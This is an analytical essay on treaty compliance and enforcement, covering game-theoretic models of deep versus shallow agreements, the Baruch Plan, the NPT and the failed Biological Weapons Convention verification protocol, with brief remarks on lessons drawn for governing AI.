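Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), accept that states generally comply well with agreements and that enforcement has played little visible part in this, but they reject the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. They give the analogy of a school district that cut its orchestras' rehearsals. Its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a rival district that kept up its support, but they may have switched to easier pieces.

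States choose their treaties in a similar way, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to violate. This selection happens when governments decide what a treaty will require. The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII concerned a later selection, that of which states join a given treaty.

A compliance rate does not measure the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. If the managerial school is right, there should be many deep agreements without enforcement. Downs and colleagues expected to find few. A finding that Chayes and Chayes cite in support of the managerial school fits this expectation just as well. The political scientist Robert Keohane reviewed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough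 to raise a serious question of whether to comply. That may mean that the United States is law-abiding, or that its commitments seldom required much that it would not have done anyway.

### Why deeper agreements are harder to keep

The theoretical argument uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two states choose in every round whether to comply with an agreement or cheat. A state receives T (temptation) if it cheats while the other complies, R (reward) if both comply, P (punishment) if both cheat, and S (sucker's payoff) if it complies while the other cheats. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In a single round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both do better if both comply than if both cheat.

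Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to the current one. Suppose that each state answers any violation by abandoning the agreement for good, which game theorists call the grim strategy. A state that always complies receives R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and P ever after. Complying is at least as good when

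R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Rearranging gives

(T − R) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](R − P)

The left side is the one-time gain from cheating, and the right side is the present value of the cooperation the cheater loses. Solving for δ gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which we can use to compare a shallow agreement with a deep one.

| | Shallow agreement | Deep agreement |
|---|---|---|
| T, R, P | 5, 3, 1 | 15, 6, 1 |
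| One-time gain from cheating (T − R) | 2 | 9 |
| Loss in each later period (R − P) | 2 | 5 |
| Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | 0.5 | about 0.64 |
| Lowest δ if cheating pays for two periods before anyone notices | about 0.71 | about 0.80 |

The deep agreement would give each state 6 per period instead of 3, but two states with a δ of 0.6 can sustain only the shallow one. A state that breaks the deep agreement gains 9 and suffers a future loss worth only 1.5 × 5, or 7.5. A further penalty of 1.5, such as a fine or the loss of some aid, would close the gap. If the states cannot arrange one, they will sign the shallow agreement and comply with it fully.

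The last row of the table supports part of the managerial case. Faster detection makes cheating less attractive even when the penalty stays the same, so transparency helps enforce the agreement. But this works only because somebody reacts to what is revealed. If the other state saw the violation and kept complying, the cheater would collect T indefinitely.

A deeper agreement requires a higher δ only if the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit. If T in the deep agreement were 11 instead of 15, the gain from cheating and the later loss would both be 5, and a δ of 0.5 would be enough, as in the shallow case. Temptation does grow faster in the tariff model that Downs and colleagues built, in which both countries start from tariffs of 100 percent and δ is 0.95. A treaty cutting tariffs by 5 percent needs only two periods of punishment, while even permanent punishment cannot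 sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures follow from assumed payoffs, which nobody has measured for a real treaty.

Some agreements are not prisoner's dilemmas. Once states have common rules for bank transfers or emergencies at sea, none gains by being the only one to depart from them. Full compliance with such agreements is unsurprising, and they may still be very useful.

### The evidence from arms, trade and the environment

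The arms agreements of the 1970s are a good example. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at existing levels, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both could add submarine missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have reduced launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985. With the cruise missiles it permitted, total nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to 70 percent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat found a "remarkable compatibility" between these limits and what both sides already planned.

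Compliance was worse under an older and more ambitious treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It limited the warships of the main naval powers, and Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that all of them violated it on purpose. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by about 20 percent, which neither unclear terms nor an inability to comply explains. The article's most dramatic example, the battleship *Yamato*, was not a violation, because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

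In trade, enforcement grew stronger as commitments deepened. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When members agreed to much larger concessions in the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, they also removed that veto and made permission to retaliate nearly automatic. GATT had some enforcement even with the veto, since the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it brought under it between 1974 and 1994. European governments similarly gave their Court of Justice more power to punish violations as they integrated further.

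Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a rough count of enforcement provisions in 50 multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Of these, 35 contained no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. The correlation between the depth of an agreement and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74.

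That association is strong, but its cause is unclear. The researchers measured depth by how much behavior had changed since each agreement was signed. Enforcement may have produced the change, or governments that already wanted change may have been readier to accept enforcement. Downs acknowledges the main gap. A proper test would compare deep agreements that differ only in whether anyone enforces them, but there are too few unenforced ones. The data do show that governments behave as if enforcement mattered when the obligations are heavy.

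### Agreements that do not fit so easily

Chayes and Chayes defend starting with a weak treaty. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution began as a general promise to cooperate and would have looked empty in 1980, but its members added limits on sulfur emissions in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. The ozone treaties followed a similar course.

Other agreements that start shallow stay shallow. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Action Plan, which won consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased. In the 1998 article, Downs compared 14 environmental agreements that began with broad membership and soft obligations with seven that began with few members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted others. The typical agreement in the first group achieved significantly less, even after allowing for its size, and nearly a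 third of the group seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership in the second group roughly quadrupled on average. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers only 21 agreements and they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Starting small also works only where the founders can gain a good deal without the states left outside.

A shallow treaty might also change what states want, by spreading information or strengthening domestic groups that favor the rule. Downs doubts that information explains much of this change, since non-members also learn about environmental dangers. Prices and technology often matter more. For example, American chemical companies supported the ozone treaty once they had substitutes to sell. There is better evidence for the effect on domestic groups, because citizens of partly democratic countries have used human rights treaties in lawsuits and campaigns.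 The model leaves out such pressure because it treats each state as a single player with fixed payoffs.

The hardest cases for Downs and colleagues are deep agreements without formal sanctions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues admit that such agreements exist, but question how deep these two were, because the Soviet system that would have built the missiles was disappearing. That objection is fair for START but less convincing for the INF Treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Each side could also answer a violation by withdrawing, which counts as enforcement in their model. The threat of withdrawal may have helped to hold the INF Treaty together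 for three decades, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

Later work has not settled the matter. The managerial school's three causes of noncompliance poorly explain how states complied with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution. The protocol's text was clear, the parties had enough time, and those with more political capacity complied no better than the rest. But Breitmeier and colleagues found more compliance in environmental regimes where rules were deep or dense, which counts against the view that demanding rules invite cheating. The two findings are compatible if willing governments both write demanding rules and keep them.

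Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that before states can enforce a deal, they must agree on which one, and they usually prefer different ones. When states place a high value on future payoffs (a high δ), a deal is easier to enforce, but better terms are also worth more over time, so each side has reason to hold out for them. Fearon also notes that governments have no incentive to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. The treaties we can study therefore come disproportionately from issues where enforcement looked manageable.

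This means that the argument from failed regimes can't be answered just by saying that states usually keep their word. But it supports only part of the skeptics' fourth premise. Downs and colleagues think that deep cooperation is difficult without enforcement, but also that governments can sometimes set up that enforcement.

### Signs that a regime constrains its members

A compliance rate doesn't show whether a rule restrained states or merely described what they already planned to do. The most direct evidence of restraint is a loss that a member accepted because of the rule. Tanker owners who installed separate ballast tanks under the shipping rules of 1978 lost cargo space, which few would have given up voluntarily. For governments, what they did under an agreement should be compared with their budgets and procurement plans from before the negotiations. That comparison gives little evidence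 that SALT I restrained its parties.

A reversed policy is even stronger evidence that an agreement changed a state's behavior, because the earlier plan is on record. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Soviet officials insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. In 1989 Japan gave up its legal right to exempt itself from a ban on the ivory trade. The head of its environment agency said this was "to avoid isolation in the international community".

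Chayes and Chayes present the radar case as an example of persuasion, although the United States had tied the radar to progress on further arms agreements. They acknowledge threats in the ivory case, where the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other members of the wildlife treaty threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Downs would count all of this as enforcement, since his definition covers any threatened loss large enough to offset the gain from cheating. A definition this broad makes the theory hard to refute. Whether persuasion or enforcement caused the reversals, they are evidence that the rules constrained some states.

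A government's compliance with a ruling against it is similarly informative, especially when the government is powerful and had defended its conduct in earnest. It has shown what it wanted to do and then done something else. An absence of disputes is much harder to interpret. Downs observes that punishment will be rare where the threat of it works, but it will also be rare where the rules require nothing that anyone minds doing.

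## The Baruch Plan and the control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up eventually if an international agency took control of the world's uranium. The Soviet Union refused the terms. No treaty followed, and by 1964 five countries had tested the bomb.

### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power company, chaired the group, and its best-known member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

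The consultants set out to design an inspection system but rejected inspection as the main safeguard. Most of the steps that turn uranium into reactor fuel also lead toward a bomb. If states could carry out these steps for peaceful purposes and only promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what a legal plant was for. The report cites an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs, would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working.

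The consultants doubted that anyone good enough to be an inspector would want the job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind, because they could not search effectively for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. A government that suspected its neighbor of cheating would also have a reason to start its own secret program.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous activities away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. States could still do research and run power reactors, using "denatured" fuel that the report's consultants believed was unsuitable for weapons. If anyone other than the Authority began to mine or enrich uranium, that would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. The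 Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages, with the bombs last. Acheson's committee stressed in its cover letter that the plan set no date for ending American bomb production. The committee was nervous about even the first stage, because it estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable rival as much as a year in a five-year bomb program.

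### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. Mining executives lobbied him against international ownership, and his version gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium deposits, a vaguer term that left room for private mining.

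Baruch's main addition was punishment. The report had relied on openness and cooperation, with no immediate penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his speech of June 14, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded penalties fixed in advance for offenses such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and he insisted that no great power be able to veto them in the Security Council. Because the plants would be spread around the world, he reasoned, a country could seize one and might then need only 12 months to build a bomb, rather than the several years it might need starting from nothing. That would leave little time for debate.

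Baruch kept the stages and spelled out the American part more explicitly. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. A survey of the world's uranium would come near the start. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for lessons about AI and similar technologies, calls this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto". Washington could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then abandon the process, having given up very little.

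Several Americans thought the fight over the Security Council veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, observed that if a great power broke the treaty, the other parties could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Council decided. Acheson agreed. But Baruch had told the public the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

### The Soviet reply and the slow end of the talks

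Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal on June 19 that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. States would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, and a committee would then consider how to check compliance.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | The international Authority, which also owns the mines | The Authority, with looser control over mines | National governments |
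| American bombs | Handed over at the last stage, with no date for ending production | Production ends and stocks go once controls and penalties work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checking | Inspection limited by international ownership | The same, with a guaranteed right of access | A committee would work out methods |
| Punishment | No fixed penalties | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

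In July Gromyko rejected the American plan in whole and in part, and called inspection incompatible with national sovereignty. The Soviet position later softened, at least on paper. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows from Stalin's files that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. These bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

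Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of 1946. On December 30, the commission adopted a report containing his main proposals by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune's account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. When Baruch resigned a few days later, Truman called the vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the plan.

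The talks then went on for almost three years. The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947, and the commission rejected 12 Soviet amendments and produced a second report in September. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted that the negotiators had reached an impasse. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that fall by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly suspended the talks. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952 (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, 2026).

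### Would different choices have produced a treaty?

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. It therefore helps to imagine changing the causes one at a time, and then together.

Even if Stalin had sincerely accepted inspectors in 1946, that alone would not have satisfied the United States, although Americans at the time preferred to blame the plan's failure on Soviet resistance to inspection. Washington's own experts had just concluded that inspection gave no security while states still owned the dangerous plants. The Soviet Union would also have had to accept international ownership, which Gromyko called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

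Good evidence also supports the opposite charge, that the American offer was insincere or at least too demanding. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Yet the original Acheson-Lilienthal report would probably have fared no better. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, the Soviet press asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition, which the report had also allowed.

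A much more generous offer, in which the United States gave up its bombs first, would have failed in Washington. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had agreed to confirm Baruch without a hearing only after receiving a written assurance that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. The army was also shrinking quickly, and American planners saw the bomb as important to the defense of Europe.

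Secrecy did harm on both sides. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would find targets for an American attack. The United States knew so little about the Soviet program that many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Better information might have made American officials take an arms race, and therefore a treaty, more seriously. But it might also have led to war, because some American generals favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress could have strengthened the generals' case.

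The Soviet bomb project is a more serious obstacle, because Stalin had made it a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. Without the project, Stalin would have had more to gain from a ban, but the United States, with no rival in sight, would have had less reason to offer one. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. That would have changed Soviet foreign policy as a whole, which a different negotiating text could not have done.

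Even if both governments had been sincere and had dropped their hardest terms, they would still have had to decide who went first. If the United States destroyed its bombs before controls existed, it would have had to trust that the Soviet Union, a closed country with a large army, was not building its own. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, it would have revealed its sites to the only state that could attack them with atomic bombs. Smaller steps would have reduced each risk, but the two sides were so unequal that any sequence would have favored one of them at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe think that equality in both nuclear and conventional forces might have made a balanced bargain easier to find. The superpowers did agree to limits in SALT I in 1972, when both had large arsenals, but the agreement required little restraint from either.

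The most convincing explanation is therefore that no acceptable bargain existed, partly because this helps explain the others. Governments that expect no deal have little reason to make generous offers, stop their weapons programs or reveal their secrets. Confidence in this conclusion should be moderate, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and the conclusion depends a good deal on what they believe about Stalin.

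### The smaller bargain that followed

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with far less power than either American plan had proposed. It does not own the world's mines or enrichment plants. Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its accounts against their own measurements and evidence from seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of material in time for others to react. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The consultants of 1946 had thought an arrangement much like this could not provide security.

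The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made such safeguards compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep theirs, and promised only to negotiate toward disarmament in good faith. Because the treaty did not require either superpower to disarm, it avoided the question of who would disarm first, which had blocked the Baruch Plan. Both superpowers also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

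Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them during the 1970s. We can use these figures to calculate the effectiveness score, which divides the improvement achieved by the improvement possible. We take the five nuclear powers of the mid-1960s as the best attainable result. If 15 states would have had the bomb without the regime, the score is (15 − 9) ÷ (15 − 5), or 0.6. The score is 0.8 if 25 states would have had it, but only 0.2 if 10 would have.

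Kennedy's figure was a warning, and using it as a baseline overstates the treaty's effect. Many members never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan had weapons programs in the 1970s and gave them up mainly because the United States pressed them to. The treaty deserves some credit for the low number of nuclear-armed states, since it gave governments a common rule and inspectors a right of entry, but nobody can say how much.

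India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea is the only state to have joined, left and then tested a bomb. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991.

In the known failures, either inspectors missed a secret program or other states failed to stop one that inspectors had detected. In Iraq, inspectors missed a large secret program during the 1980s, some of it at a site they visited regularly, because they checked mainly what the government had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to adopt it. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that plutonium samples did not match the government's declaration, but other states could not agree on a response strong enough to stop the program. Iran hid an enrichment plant at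 Natanz until an opposition group revealed it in 2002, and its program has remained in dispute ever since.

That dispute also kept the treaty's latest review conference from agreeing on a final document. The four-week conference ended in New York on May 22, 2026. According to diplomats in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded nuclear facilities. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, and its president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

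That may overstate the missing document's effect on the treaty. The NPT is in trouble, but it is not yet a hollowed-out regime, because its obligations and inspections do not depend on a conference text and its members still expressed general support for it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences stalled over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation. Under consensus rules, one dispute can block agreement on everything else. The attacks on safeguarded sites are more worrying, because a government that expects to be bombed despite inspections has less reason to admit inspectors. Six months later, the divisions extended to disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according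 to Khotcholava (2026) in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

### What a regime that never existed can show

The Atomic Development Authority was never created, so it has no compliance record. Nobody knows whether its staff would have detected a secret mine, or whether governments would have punished a violator. The case is therefore not evidence that inspection or international ownership fails in practice.

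Two of the plan's technical assumptions were mistaken. Nobody found a way to denature reactor fuel so that it could not be used in weapons, and prospectors later found uranium where the experts of 1946 had not expected it. An Authority that relied on either assumption would have had to change its rules or miss some dangerous activity.

The case provides evidence about whether states can agree in the first place. It shows that a government can adopt a radical plan as official policy and still have no terms its main rival will accept. The plan's failure did not rule out smaller agreements, since the United States and the Soviet Union later helped create the IAEA and the NPT. One negotiation cannot establish how often such attempts fail.

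The Baruch Plan failed mainly because of the structure of the problem it addressed. Baruch's penalties and his quarrel over the veto made agreement less likely, but the same states would probably have refused a better-drafted plan.

Writers on AI mostly use the Baruch Plan as a warning. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Others have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, while Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology.

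## The Biological Weapons Convention and the missing inspections

The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspection was too weak a safeguard for atomic energy. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections at all. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons, and nearly 190 states now belong to it. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran the largest biological weapons program in history while it was a member.

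### A ban that depends on purpose

Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters defined the ban by purpose instead of listing forbidden agents because vaccine makers and hospitals work with many of the organisms that a weapons program would want, and a few toxins are also medicines.

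The convention's wording is broad enough to cover organisms that nobody had made in 1972, but it also makes violations hard to prove. A dangerous germ in a government laboratory is not proof of a violation, because the laboratory may be testing a vaccine. Proof requires evidence of what the government intended, which usually means documents or a witness from inside.

A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained. The charge was weak, but a well-founded complaint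 against a permanent member could have been vetoed too.

In 1986 the members added a yearly exchange of information, which they later widened to cover vaccine plants and past weapons programs. The exchange is voluntary in practice. Between 1987 and 1995, only 70 of the 139 members submitted anything, and 11 took part every year, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology.

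### Why the authors accepted a treaty without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before treaty negotiations had got far. His advisers saw little military use for them, because their effects were slow and unpredictable and because the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They also worried that an American program would show poorer countries the way to a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

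The United States gave up nothing by signing because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons. It would have liked to check Soviet compliance, but it doubted the weapons' value and did not think the risk of Soviet cheating justified a long dispute over inspections. Britain proposed a separate biological weapons treaty in 1968 and said then that verification was not technically possible. Its 1969 draft would still have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but the United States and the Soviet Union left that provision out of the text they agreed on in 1971.

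The treaty therefore required little change from the United States but a great deal from the Soviet Union, which had an active program, and nothing in it deterred cheating. Downs and colleagues would expect the Soviet Union to violate such an agreement.

### The Soviet and Iraqi programs

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons program around the time the treaty took effect. They placed much of it in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. Estimates of the program's total workforce in the late 1980s run as high as 60,000, but they depend heavily on the memories of a few participants.

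In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Because outsiders had no right to visit the site, they argued about the outbreak for more than a decade, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The Soviet weapons program became known mainly through people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992.

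President Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992, and Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to mutual visits. The visits stopped within a few years because they could not agree on access, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, under the terms that ended the Gulf War, so its 1980s program violated only a signatory's weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Even with powers that no government would grant voluntarily, UN inspectors took until 1995 to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* notes that the inspectors quickly saw when a site did not fit its stated purpose but had more trouble getting hard proof.

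Nobody knows how many other members cheated. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* put the number of countries that had or sought biological weapons at five when the treaty took effect and roughly a dozen by the early 2000s. Such counts come from intelligence agencies and deserve caution. Iraq was on most of the lists in 2002, but after the 2003 invasion American investigators found that it had no active program.

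### The protocol talks of 1995 to 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations and the new treaty on chemical weapons persuaded governments to reconsider inspections. A panel of government experts studied the options in 1992 and 1993 and, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, concluded that declarations combined with on-site inspections could deter violations. But Kenneth Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the negotiations that followed, calls the panel's results "vague and inconclusive" in *The BWC Protocol* (2004).

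A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding supplement to the convention. The group's mandate included something for every bloc. Western governments got measures to promote compliance, and Russia got a promise to discuss definitions of the convention's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, got measures to carry out Article X, in which members promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. The group made all decisions by consensus.

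In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a 210-page compromise. States would have to declare the biodefense and biotechnology sites that a weapons program could most easily use. Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random and could visit others to clear up questions about a declaration. A member could also demand a short-notice investigation of a suspicious site, an outbreak of disease or an alleged attack.

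Tucker explains that Tóth's draft was meant to make cheating more complicated, not to detect it as reliably as nuclear or chemical inspections do. Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA official, argued that a cheat would prefer to hide inside a commercial plant, where equipment and staff attract no notice. If the plant had to be declared and might be visited, the cheat would have to build a secret site and risk its discovery.

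On July 25, 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Mahley said the protocol would do little to deter cheats, who could work in places that nobody had to declare. He said it would also expose American companies' trade secrets and give too little protection to American biodefense work. He objected, too, to other countries' attempts to use the talks against export controls. A review in Washington had counted 37 problems with the text.

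Mahley and MacEachin largely agreed that the protocol would drive a cheating state to undeclared sites. MacEachin thought this worthwhile because secret sites are riskier to run, while Mahley thought it made the visits useless. Who is right depends on how well intelligence agencies can find secret laboratories. The Soviet case is not encouraging, since much about the program stayed hidden until Pasechnik defected.

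Other governments considered going on without the United States but soon gave up the idea, partly because the American biotechnology industry was so large. At the review conference that autumn, the Americans proposed nine voluntary measures instead, such as national criminal laws and codes of conduct for scientists. On the last day they asked the conference to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other governments refused, and Tóth suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing outright.

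### Would the talks have failed anyway?

Russia wanted the protocol to define more than a dozen terms and to set the quantities of germs that a site could hold without suspicion. Ward argues that this would have replaced the question of intent with a legal safe harbor for a secret program. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, and it again blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on bad meat, although Yeltsin had admitted otherwise.

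Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted an expert panel with power to overrule a country that refused to export biological equipment. A government defending a refusal before the panel might have had to reveal its intelligence sources. The four countries also wanted to abolish the Australia Group, in which exporting countries coordinate such refusals. Tóth's text left out most of these demands, and the objections continued. Russia and China demanded that he delete the provision for investigating suspicious outbreaks, the one tool designed for an event like Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted a right to turn investigators away on national security grounds.

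Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired an American scientists' group on biological weapons, wrote shortly before the rejection and mostly blamed the United States. In her account, American negotiators had weakened the text and then called it too weak. They had won exemptions for biodefense sites, a ban on taking samples during ordinary visits, and host control over where visitors could go. Mahley had told Congress in 2000 that the United States sought only greater openness and had never expected the protocol to verify the convention in the strict sense.

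Rosenberg also cites 12 trial visits by other countries, all of which led to the conclusion that such visits would be useful and could protect confidential information. The trials are good evidence that visits can protect trade secrets, but weaker evidence that they can detect a weapons program, because the hosts were cooperating and had no program to hide.

The disagreement is about whether the other objectors were bargaining. Rosenberg observes that they had criticized the text without rejecting it, and that American silence gave them cover. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country not to support the protocol in July. But on May 4 China, Iran, Pakistan and others had asked the group to set the compromise aside and return to the older draft, with all its disputed passages. Ward himself recalls that China and some of the same states attacked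 the chairman's text in the chemical weapons talks and later settled for concessions.

Ward's claim that failure was inevitable is therefore too strong. Without the American rejection, the talks would probably have dragged on or produced a weaker protocol than Tóth's. Even Tóth's text might have made a second Biopreparat harder to run, but a protocol without outbreak investigations would have added much less. Neither witness was neutral. Because the United States left first, the other governments never had to say what they would accept in the end.

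### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has nearly all the verification measures the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare their weapons and relevant industrial plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may shield equipment and papers unrelated to the charge.

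| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Voluntary in practice | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Response to suspicion | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Challenge inspection, which no member has ever requested |
| How members decide | Consensus | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails |
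| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $2 million | More than €80 million |

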